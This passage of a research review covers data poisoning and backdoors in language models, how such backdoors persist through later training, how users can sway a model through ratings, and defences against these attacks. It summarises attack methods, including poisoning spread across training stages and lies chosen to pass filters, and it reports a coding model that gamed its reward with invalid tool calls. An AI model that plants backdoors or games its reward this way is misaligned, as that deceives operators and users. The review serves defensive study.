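Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned examples than clean ones. The models that exceeded 2% leaked credentials without the trigger often enough that a tester could catch them.

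### Clean data that makes poison work

Clean data can hide a backdoor, and in some cases it also helps create one. Clarke and colleagues found that archaic bird names had little effect until they added modern ones, and they got a starker result with lists of numbers. In that experiment, they told a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists for a user with a particular name. A second model trained on only those lists never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it didn't.

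The extra training steps don't explain this, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4.0% of the time. The clean data also had to match the poison in task and format. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean lists, the German disappeared.

Clarke and colleagues turn their explanation for the bird names into a toy model with two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Training in this model mildly favors small changes. The task feature is much larger than the trigger feature, so tying the hidden trait to the task takes a smaller change, and training does this until clean examples rule the task out.

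In the toy model, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is used in conversation is

*L* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)]

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the resistance to blaming the task and the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives these results:

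| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match, *q* | Trait transmitted, *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | n/a | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

As the amount of matching clean data grows, the last term vanishes and *L* depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may reconcile the result with the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found, since their datasets already contained plenty of matching clean data. The Llama experiment, for instance, included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example.

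The toy model is only a rough guide. With perfectly matching clean data, it predicts the strongest effect when about half the examples are poisoned, but the main experiment peaked at 30%. It can't explain why another model learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also doesn't account for the limit on how much clean data helps. Once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor.

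The effect also occurs in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of some digits, each with a small mark and the wrong label. It then misclassified 9.8% of marked images of other digits in the intended way. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits in those 500 images raised this rate to 60.5%, but adding as many clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

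As with the bird names, an example's effect can't be determined from the example alone. A supplier's data could pass a test when checked by itself and still plant a backdoor once an operator adds its own clean examples of the same task. Influence scores are limited in a similar way, because each score describes an example's effect within one particular dataset.

### Poison spread over several training stages

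Developers usually fine-tune an assistant on sample answers first and then train it on people's preferences between answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can reach more than one of these stages. Its backdoor made models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals (2%) in the first stage's training data made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time.

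Clean preference training then brought the rate close to zero. This happened both with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model learns from such pairs and scores the assistant's answers. A developer who tested the finished assistant would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

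The first-stage poisoning still had some effect, because poisoning a small share of the preference data worked better when the first stage had been poisoned too. On the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to two different datasets, so equal total percentages don't mean equal numbers of examples.

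Combining the attacks mattered more with reinforcement learning. Poisoning only the first stage, or only 5% of the reward model's data, had almost no effect. Doing both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

An attack that poisoned the first and last of three stages was less successful, because the clean round of DPO between them suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that poisoning the later reward model could not bring it back. A backdoor planted during DPO did persist into the final stage. In another test, two attackers used different triggers, and when both triggers appeared together, the poison from the later stage dominated.

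Each update in continual fine-tuning is another training stage, so checking each update's data separately could miss poison that works only in combination with poison from other updates. Sanderson and colleagues tested at most three stages, so it remains unclear whether small amounts of poison would add up over dozens of updates. The next section covers users' ratings, which are often the source of preference data.

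### Do later clean updates remove a planted behavior?

Further training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. The decline was slow in pretraining. Examples that directly contradicted the planted behavior worked much faster, and about 100 of them cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor to below 30%. But an operator must know or guess what the attacker planted to choose such examples.

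Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while a backdoor designed to last kept more than 99%. The durable backdoor lasted because its gradient was more similar to that of the clean task, so learning the clean task also reinforced the backdoor. On a scale where 1 means that two gradients point the same way, the ordinary backdoor had a similarity of 0.20 with the clean task, and one round of clean training cut its success rate from 100% to 70%. The durable backdoor had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. The attacker in this study trained and released the whole model, which gives far more control than adding examples to someone else's update.

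Cui and colleagues also report that methods for preventing forgetting, such as replay, can help preserve a backdoor. These methods protect whatever the model has learned, including anything an attacker planted.

Fine-tuning on clean data can even make a dormant backdoor usable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then turned the models into computer-operating agents using only clean data. The planted behavior, running an attacker's command, was rare after pretraining because the models had not yet learned to act as agents. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them to do so, and DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed it afterwards. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with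 another. The smallest agent reached only 13.1% with the more effective trigger.

Hu and colleagues' clean training may have failed to remove the backdoor because it didn't target the backdoored behavior. Ordinary training in computer use doesn't train an agent to stop running one particular command. Sanderson and colleagues succeeded with preference training on harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because backdoors have also survived training meant to make a model harmless. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors that made a model write insecure code stayed active through reinforcement learning meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

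Some defenders try to overwrite an unknown backdoor by planting a known one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the old ones. In the other cases, the old backdoor persisted or weakened, or its trigger began to set off the new response. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed nearly all the remaining old backdoors. One of the cleaned models behaved normally, but the researchers still found traces of the old trigger in its internal states.

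None of this later training helps users who receive the model right after the poisoned update.

### One fixed response or a general behavior?

There is strong evidence that a few examples can plant one fixed response. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from at most 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and at most 15 in one with 7 billion. Still, none of these experiments planted a behavior in a language model by training it once on a single example.

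The numbers generally rise when the behavior is more complicated or has to survive later training.

| Planted behavior | Training | Poisoned examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading one chosen picture | Last layer only | 1, with 100 exposures | 100% |
| Misreading one chosen picture | Whole network | 50 | About 60% |
| Writing gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at every model size |
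| Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 90 | Over 90%, before preference training |
| Leaking credentials as an agent | Fine-tuning | Usually 1,000 or more | At least 90% |
| Running an attacker's command | Pretraining, then clean training | About 500,000 | 92.7%, at least once in 32 tries |

These experiments used different models and measures of success, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from the behavior itself. The last row gives the number of documents Hu and colleagues used, which may not be the minimum needed. With only 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, their agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full number.

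Comparisons within a single study are more convincing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a model learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase from fewer than 900 examples. A hidden loyalty that had to shape the model's behavior in varied situations took a training file of about 60,000 examples, and it still appeared only 70% to 77% of the time. A complicated trigger also raises the number of examples needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers with up to ten parts that all had to be present. With ten parts, the model failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples in most runs.

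However, a general behavior doesn't always need thousands of examples. Complying with harmful requests covers many subjects, but 90 examples were enough to plant it. The model could presumably already write most of those answers and only had to stop refusing, much as a single example could restore refusals in models that had once learned them. The model had no similar existing ability to draw on for the hidden loyalty.

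## What changes when users and the model itself supply the next examples?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data in advance. But in a product that trains on its own use, the model writes the answers, users react to them, and both go into the next update. An example that changes the model can therefore also change the data the model trains on later.

A small difference can grow when users and the model supply the next examples. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 1% of its answers, and users reward the phrase every time. On average, policy-gradient training, a basic form of reinforcement learning, raises the phrase's log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers containing the phrase. A phrase that appears more often is rewarded more often, so it spreads faster.

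Suppose one early example raises the share to 1.1% in a second copy of the model. By the time the first copy reaches 5%, the second reaches about 8.4%, so the gap has grown from 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. If both copies had trained on the same fixed set of answers containing the phrase, the second would be at only about 5.5%. The gap closes once both copies use the phrase nearly all the time.

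### Replay and intervention

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define an example's effect when a model helps produce its own data. Both compare the actual model with one that saw the example but did not learn from it. In replay, the second model then trains on the same later data as the actual model, while in intervention it collects its own.

The two definitions agree if the later data come from a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as a dataset someone assembled beforehand. Influence functions on fixed data measure replay, and so does rerunning a saved update without a suspect example. For a slight change in how much the model learns from an example, Rege proves that

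intervention effect = average replay effect + effect of the change in later data

Replay leaves out the last term, which can be large enough to reverse the answer.

### A case in which replay gets the direction wrong

Rege's proof uses a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. The learner becomes more likely to choose an option after it gives a reward. If A gives a reward, the learner adds (learning rate ÷ chance of choosing A) to the log-odds of choosing A. If B does, the learner subtracts (learning rate ÷ chance of choosing B) from them. Dividing by the chance makes updates larger for options the learner rarely chooses.

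Suppose the learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing A, chooses it, and receives a reward. The first update, with a learning rate of 0.275, raises the chance of A to 50%. In the second round, the learning rate is 2 and both arms always give a reward. The table shows the chance of choosing A after both rounds, with and without the first update.

| Second-round choice | Learned from first reward | Did not learn from it | Difference |
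|---|---|---|---|
| A, held fixed | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.017 |
| B, held fixed | 0.018 | 0.023 | −0.005 |
| Made afresh, on average | 0.500 | 0.267 | +0.233 |

Replay gives a negative effect whichever arm the learner chose second. Without the first reward, A would have had a 25% chance of being chosen, so a second-round reward from A would have added 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 to its log-odds. With the first reward, it adds only 4. The first reward also makes a later reward from B lower A's log-odds by more.

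But the first reward doubled the chance that the learner would choose A in the second round, and the arm chosen in that round ends up dominating. When the learner makes the second choice again instead of repeating the logged one, the first reward nearly doubles A's final chance. An engineer who replayed the log of a single run would conclude that the reward had worked against A.

(The starting chance and first learning rate come from Rege's proof, which considers a slight change in the first reward's weight. These figures remove its effect on learning completely.)

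The gap between intervention and replay depends on the large second step. If both learning rates are a tenth as large, the first reward raises A's final chance by 0.020 under intervention and by an average of 0.016 under replay. Rege proves that the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the rate is small enough and neither arm's chance gets close to zero. However, at a constant learning rate, the upper limit on the gap also grows with the square of the number of later rounds, so small steps are less reassuring if the operator plans to keep updating the model for years.

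### When are logs enough?

An engineer can sometimes find the intervention effect from a log, without another experiment. In the bandit, suppose the log contains many runs in which the learner was updated on the first reward. Half continue with A and half with B. Without that reward, a quarter would have continued with A and three-quarters with B. The engineer can weight the A runs by 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 and the B runs by 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5, then recalculate where each run would have ended. The weighted average is 0.267, which matches the table.

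This works only if the model affects later data solely through the actions recorded in the log. The engineer must know the update rule and the probability of each action, and must be able to calculate the final measurement from the logged data. Any sequence of actions the changed model could take must also have been possible for the original model.

Some recommendation systems already record what this method needs. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), Pinterest makes random choices for some of its traffic and logs the probability of each choice. But the system assumes that each choice affects only the current request, so the resulting model can't predict how today's choice will change next month's data.

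For a chat assistant, the first condition may fail because a changed model can affect later data by routes that the log misses. For example, people might read a review of the new version, or try it in conversations that the operator doesn't record, and then ask different questions or stop using it. Users' reactions to a logged answer can be unpredictable without violating the condition, as long as they would react to that answer in the same way whichever version of the model wrote it. Rege proves that logs are not enough in general when later data depend on the model in some unknown way other than through the logged answers. In one of the constructions, the second observation is a fair coin toss unless someone changes the model, in which case the odds shift by an amount that differs between environments. All these environments produce identical logs, so no analysis of the logs can determine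 how the data would have changed.

Long conversations make the estimate less reliable even when the conditions hold, because the weights for individual actions multiply. If the changed model were 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that record would get a weight of about 13,800, and a few such records would dominate the estimate.

A compromise is to let the changed model collect new data for a limited number of rounds, then assume that later data would come from the original process. Rege gives a formula for the resulting error, which is small if the change has little effect on the later rounds or if those rounds have little effect on the outcome. An operator could also run the two models on separate random groups of users. An ordinary A/B test does this with two fixed checkpoints, but to measure the feedback effect, each model would have to keep training on data from its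 own group.

### Can one user's ratings change everyone's answers?

Users of a chat assistant usually can't write its training answers, but they can prompt it and rate its responses. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is enough to teach a model something false. Broadly, a simulated user gets the model to sometimes make a false claim, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down.

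In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. The hostile user had supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. Some of the hostile ratings promoted the claim that an invented animal was real. Before training, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about the animal 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an operator who checked only such tests would not have noticed the attack.

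The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In updates of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them hostile, the model went back to its original answers about the animal. Even 5,000 hostile ratings among 10,000 examples produced the false claim in only 16% of answers, but when the researchers put 200 false answers directly into the training data, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. Limiting users to prompts and ratings therefore gave considerable protection against this kind of claim.

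It gave less protection against insecure code. With the standard 200 hostile ratings, the model used an insecure pattern in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact. This fits the earlier evidence that one or a few examples mostly bring out existing abilities.

The training method also mattered. The main experiments used KTO, which trains on separate "good" and "bad" ratings. With DPO, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but the attack appears much weaker with DPO.

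These results assume that the operator trains directly on users' prompts and ratings, and that one user's 200 ratings all go into the same small update. The experiments used open models and simulated logs, with none of the filters a commercial operator might apply. They support the claim that one user can affect everybody else, but they don't show that a single rating is enough to do so.

### Products that already learn this way

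Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes releasing new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

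The signal is whether users accept Tab's suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favors showing a suggestion when users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

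Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per cycle. Cursor doesn't say how many of those requests enter an update, so the per-cycle figure is only an upper limit.

The company later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle they collect billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint, convert users' responses into rewards, update all the weights, and deploy the new checkpoint if a set of tests shows no significant regressions.

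In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It's unclear how much of Composer's later progress came from live feedback. Cursor attributes Composer 2.5's improvements to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

Token counts can make one user's share of updates like these seem smaller than it is. If a typical programming task used 100,000 tokens, 2 billion tokens would come from only 20,000 tasks. Cursor has not published the number of interactions or users behind each Composer update, and either would give a better estimate of that share.

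Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases in which training increased the reward without improving the product. At first, they discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. When Composer was likely to fail a task, it could therefore avoid a penalty by making an invalid call, and training encouraged it to do so. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

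The second problem was that training favored asking the user for clarification over attempting a risky edit, because Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward. In both cases, the model's new behavior removed the examples that would have counted against it.

The companies behind the large chat assistants have published much less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that contractors review real conversations and that opting out doesn't remove earlier eligible conversations, but it doesn't show which conversations affect the weights. Hillel and colleagues say that providers periodically train on users' feedback, citing OpenAI's account of an overly flattering GPT-4o update (covered in the section on release checks). There seem to be no public figures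 for how often this happens, how many ratings enter an update, or how many can come from one person. In 2025, Cursor's Tab team wrote that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid raters and released new models only every few months.

### How much protection does averaging give?

An operator with millions of users can average their feedback, which should leave any one person with little influence. That protection is missing when a model learns from only one user. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that updates a personal assistant's weights after every 16 samples. A 4-billion-weight model trained on one simulated user at a time learned that user's preferences in an average of 15 sessions. One of these users was a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists.

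With more users, the protection depends on how the operator batches their feedback. Each interaction contributes one 25-millionth of the average gradient in a single batch of 25 million, compared with 1/256 in a batch of 256. As in the poisoning experiments, adding more batches doesn't shrink an interaction's share of its own batch. Jackson and colleagues say Composer's live training needs large batches because the signal is noisy, so Composer probably benefits more from averaging. Adam can weaken that benefit for weights that only rare examples affect.

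Other users' feedback must also be relevant to counteract hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues found that with 100 hostile ratings promoting false financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% without the hostile ratings. They suggest that most ordinary ratings concern other subjects, so their gradients neither reinforce nor cancel those of the hostile ratings.

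Rare topics are the most exposed to one user's influence. Suppose an update contains a million ratings, but only 50 concern a particular small company, and 40 of those come from one angry customer. That customer supplied only 0.004% of the data but 80% of the feedback about the company. On a popular subject, thousands of other people would probably have contradicted those ratings.

Coordinated accounts can overcome averaging on common topics too. If a million users independently rate an answer up or down at random, the totals will typically differ by about 1,000. A group of 3,000 accounts that all vote the same way would stand out from that noise, despite being only 0.3% of the total. A limit on ratings per account would not stop them if each account submitted only one.

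Averaging also doesn't remove errors that affect everyone's feedback in the same way. Composer's invalid tool calls came from a gap in the reward that applied to every user's interactions, so collecting more of them would only have made the push toward invalid calls more consistent.

Protection can fail without a hostile user if the operator trains on unrepresentative feedback. If only one conversation in 100 receives a rating, a user who rates every conversation has 100 times the influence that their share of conversations suggests. People who give praise may also want something the operator doesn't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for responding to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. An operator who kept only conversations with positive feedback would include that one and leave out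 those in which the model properly refused and the user left without comment.

The model's own behavior can also limit what feedback it gets. Under Tab's simplified reward, a few early rejections in an uncommon programming language could make the model stop offering suggestions there, even if users would have accepted 40% of them. Users can't accept suggestions they never see, so the model would get little new evidence to correct the mistake. *Deep Personalization* (2026) warns of the same problem in an assistant that decides when to offer help, although that system updates its prompt and not its weights. Its remedy is to examine what users do after the assistant stays silent for moments when help might have been useful. This signal is less certain than a direct acceptance or rejection, but it gives the assistant a reason to offer help again.

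## What can limit an example's effect before and during training?

An operator can keep a bad example out of an update or limit how far it moves the weights. Keeping it out requires recognizing it, and an attacker can study the filter to get past it. Limits inside the training step apply even to bad examples nobody has recognized, but they also reduce the effect of useful ones. A few methods have mathematical guarantees, but these are either weak at practical settings or confined to small models.

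### Source records and caps

The easiest measure is to store, with each example, the account or document it came from and every update that used it. This doesn't change training, but several later measures need it. Without these records, an operator who discovers that a supplier sent poisoned data can't tell which examples to remove. If a model wrote the text, the record should include the model's version, because a model with an unusual trait can pass it on through ordinary-looking answers. The records reduce privacy because they link people to what they wrote.

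*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes capping the number of examples from each user before training. A cap of one is the simplest, but a higher cap often works better because it leaves a larger and more varied dataset. In the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, one hostile user supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings. If the cap had been five and no one else had exceeded it, that user would have supplied 5 of 1,805 ratings, or 0.3%.

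The attacker could get around this cap by using 40 accounts or by spreading the ratings over many updates. Five ratings in each daily update add up to 1,825 a year, so the operator also needs a long-term cap. On a rare topic, even five ratings could be most of the feedback, so the operator needs a separate cap by topic too.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text more easily. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how much repetition it takes. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 examples that each contained a different email address or phone number. Some of the 800 appeared once and others up to 50 times. The researchers then gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

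Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the items that had 10 copies in the training data. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 copies, and VaultGemma 1B never did. Training made three passes through the data, so 10 copies meant 30 exposures. Removing the extra copies would have reduced the exposures to three.

A filter that looks for exact copies misses reworded ones, so an attacker can get past it by rewording a claim. But a stricter filter can throw away independent reports of the same event, which are evidence that the event happened.

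### Screening by surprise

Sun and colleagues found that surprising keywords cause the most priming, so an operator could set surprising texts aside for review or rewrite them with stepping stones. Some continual-learning systems do the opposite and train mainly on surprising inputs, because the model has more to learn from them. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) warn in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* that a lie about something the model knows is always surprising, because it contradicts what the model would have predicted.

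One study tested models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights on a stream of short claims, which mixed 400 true facts about invented people with lies. Half of the lies concerned other facts about the invented people, and half contradicted real facts the models knew. A system that trained on every surprising claim then asserted 99% to 100% of the lies that contradicted known facts and 68% to 86% of those about the invented people.

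Selecting the same number of claims at random admitted lies at about the same rate as selecting by surprise, roughly 255 per 1,000 claims learned. But the model learned 88.9% of the lies about known facts under random selection, compared with 99.5% under selection by surprise. Selecting by surprise was therefore no better than chance at filtering out lies overall, and it was worse for lies about known facts.

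### Requiring evidence

Metales and Grabenheinrich then added checks that a claim had to pass before training. One compares the claim with the original model's own answer:

gap = (average loss per token on the claim) − (average loss per token on the model's own answer)

If the gap is 6 nats or more, the system holds the claim back. A 6-nat gap means the claim's tokens are, on average, about 400 times less likely than those of the model's answer. In a separate test on the smallest model, this check held back 76% of lies about known facts and 27% of true new facts. It held back true updates, such as news that an office has a new holder, about as often as lies (75% versus 77%), because both contradict what the model learned earlier.

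Another check is to have a second language model judge the claim, using a trusted source if one exists. The table gives the share of claims that two such judges accepted.

| Claim | phi4 (14 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
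| True update, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True update, no source | 4% | 1% |

The judges made few dangerous mistakes, but they rejected every true new fact that had no source. They also rejected most true updates even when the prompt included a source and said it was correct. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore added an evidence route, which accepts a held-back claim if a trusted source states the same thing, without using the judge. With phi4 as the judge and sources for half the claims, the full system learned 47% of the updates, compared with 19% for the judge alone. Lies per 1,000 learned claims fell from 23 to 9.

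The evidence route depends on attackers being unable to plant sources. In runs with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, the researchers planted a matching false source for 30% of the lies about known facts. The full system then took in 65 lies per 1,000 learned claims, more than the 41 it would have taken in with the judge alone.

They also considered an adaptive attacker who has a copy of the original model, calculates the gap for each lie, and submits only those below 6. Only 23% of the lies about known facts qualified, but each submitted lie was 4.4 times as likely to pass both the gap check and the judge. The success rate rose from 2.6% to 11.5% for phi4 and from 1.2% to 5.2% for Llama 3.2. They did not test an attacker who also targets the judge. Both judges are open models, so an attacker could run a copy of the judge and search for lies it accepts.

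Such strict checks also weaken the case for changing the weights at all. If the model may learn only what a trusted source already states, the operator could often put that source in the prompt instead. Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend this as the safer default for facts that change often. For claims with no source, they suggest, but haven't tested, waiting for several independent confirmations, which would again require good source records.

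### Why judging examples one at a time is not enough

All the filters described so far can let through a set of examples that is harmful only as a whole. Thousands of examples can each push the model slightly in the same direction, and clean examples can make poisoned ones more effective. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that weakened a model's refusals using only harmless examples, chosen because they were unusual. Another attack altered harmful examples until they passed a content filter.

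Even an accurate filter can miss enough poisoned data for an attack to succeed if the attacker submits a lot of it. If an attacker submits 3,000 malicious examples and the filter catches 99%, 30 remain. That is about as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B with an 80% success rate.

An operator should therefore also examine examples in groups, such as all those from one source or on one topic. Averaging a measurement over a group can reveal that its examples all shift the model slightly in the same direction, even when the shift is too small to detect in any single example. This works only if the grouping puts the attacker's examples together, and an attacker can spread them over many accounts and subjects.

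### Clipping each example's gradient

Per-example clipping limits the size of each example's gradient before training combines them. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, give the usual formula:

clipped gradient = gradient ÷ max(1, size of gradient ÷ *C*)

A gradient no larger than *C* stays the same, and a larger one shrinks to size *C* without changing direction.

Clipping each example's gradient before averaging can reduce a large gradient's share of the step, but most training software clips only the average. Suppose a batch has four examples whose gradients all point the same way, three of size 1 and one of size 97. Their average is 25. Clipping that average to 1 shrinks all four contributions equally, so the large one still accounts for 97% of the step. Clipping each gradient to 1 first reduces its share to 25%. In general, clipping each gradient to size *C* limits any example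 in a batch of *B* to contributing at most *C*/*B* to the average. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one exposure can then move the weights by at most η*C*/*B*.

Noor and colleagues tested clipping with *C* = 1 and batches of 64. With clipping, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced half of the addresses and numbers at 50 copies instead of 10, and Gemma 2 2B did so at 20 instead of 10. Gemma 3 1B reached that level at 50 copies with or without clipping. Clipping can delay memorization but can't prevent it, because the cap applies to each exposure and the exposures add up.

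Clipping also weakens useful examples that have large gradients, and it takes extra memory or computation because it requires computing each example's gradient separately. It limits an example's effect less tightly with Adam, which can still take a full step on a weight that only one rare example affects.

### Larger batches and fewer repetitions

Increasing *B* lowers the cap further, but only if the learning rate stays the same. Developers often raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch, and doubling both leaves η*C*/*B* unchanged.

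A limit on repetition should count every exposure, including copies, repeated passes and replay. For example, the system that Metales and Grabenheinrich built kept the 512 most surprising claims it had accepted and trained on them again, so a surprising lie that passed the checks could get extra exposures.

Too little repetition also prevents useful learning. When the stream was 30% lies, a version that trained on every claim without replay learned only 19% of the true new facts, while the surprise-driven version, which used replay, learned 80%. Limiting repetition clearly held back true facts without keeping out most of the lies, although the two tests differed in difficulty. The test for true facts required picking the right answer from at least 12, while the test for lies about known facts only required preferring the lie to the truth.

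### Damping harmful gradients

Instead of applying the same cap to every example, Antibody gives less weight to examples that look harmful. It is meant for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers supply. Before fine-tuning, extra safety training makes the model's gradients on harmful examples small. During fine-tuning, each example gets a score:

score = log P(training answer | prompt) − log P(refusal | prompt)

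If the model would rather refuse than give the training answer, the score is negative. The example's weight in the batch is

exp(score ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over the batch)

where τ controls how strongly the scores matter. Suppose τ is 1 and 15 of the 16 examples in a batch score 0, while a harmful one scores −5. The harmful example gets about 1/140 of the weight it would have had if all the weights were equal.

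Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, most of them mathematics problems and a fifth of them harmful. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 23.9% of test prompts and scored 10.9% in mathematics. With Antibody, the figures were 1.2% and 15.1%. Making the harmful gradients small in advance cut the share of harmful responses to 13.0%, and adding the weights cut it to 4.4%. The rest of the improvement came from further training that kept the model's tendency to refuse strong enough for the scores to remain reliable.

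Antibody was much weaker on a dataset of general instructions, where 24.2% of responses were still harmful. Its protection also began to fail when the learning rate was ten times its usual value. It can't identify a harmful example unless the model tends to refuse the request, so it probably wouldn't catch a false fact or an archaic bird name.

The weights don't cap an example's share either. If one example scored 5 and the other 15 scored 0, the first would get 91% of the weight.

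### Differential privacy as a formal cap

Differential privacy limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome of training. The standard method clips each gradient and then adds random noise:

gradient used = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ *B*

The noise is in proportion to *C*, the most that any example can contribute, so it obscures whether a particular example was there. The guarantee is

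P(outcome with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

An outcome can be any property of the finished model, such as whether it recommends a certain bank. The probabilities come from the randomness of training. A lower privacy level, ε, gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small constant, often 0.00001.

At level 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, so an outcome that had a 1% chance without the example has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ. At level 8, the multiplier is about 2,981, so the limit for the same outcome is far above 100% and rules nothing out. It still restricts very rare outcomes, since a one-in-a-million chance could rise to at most about 0.3%.

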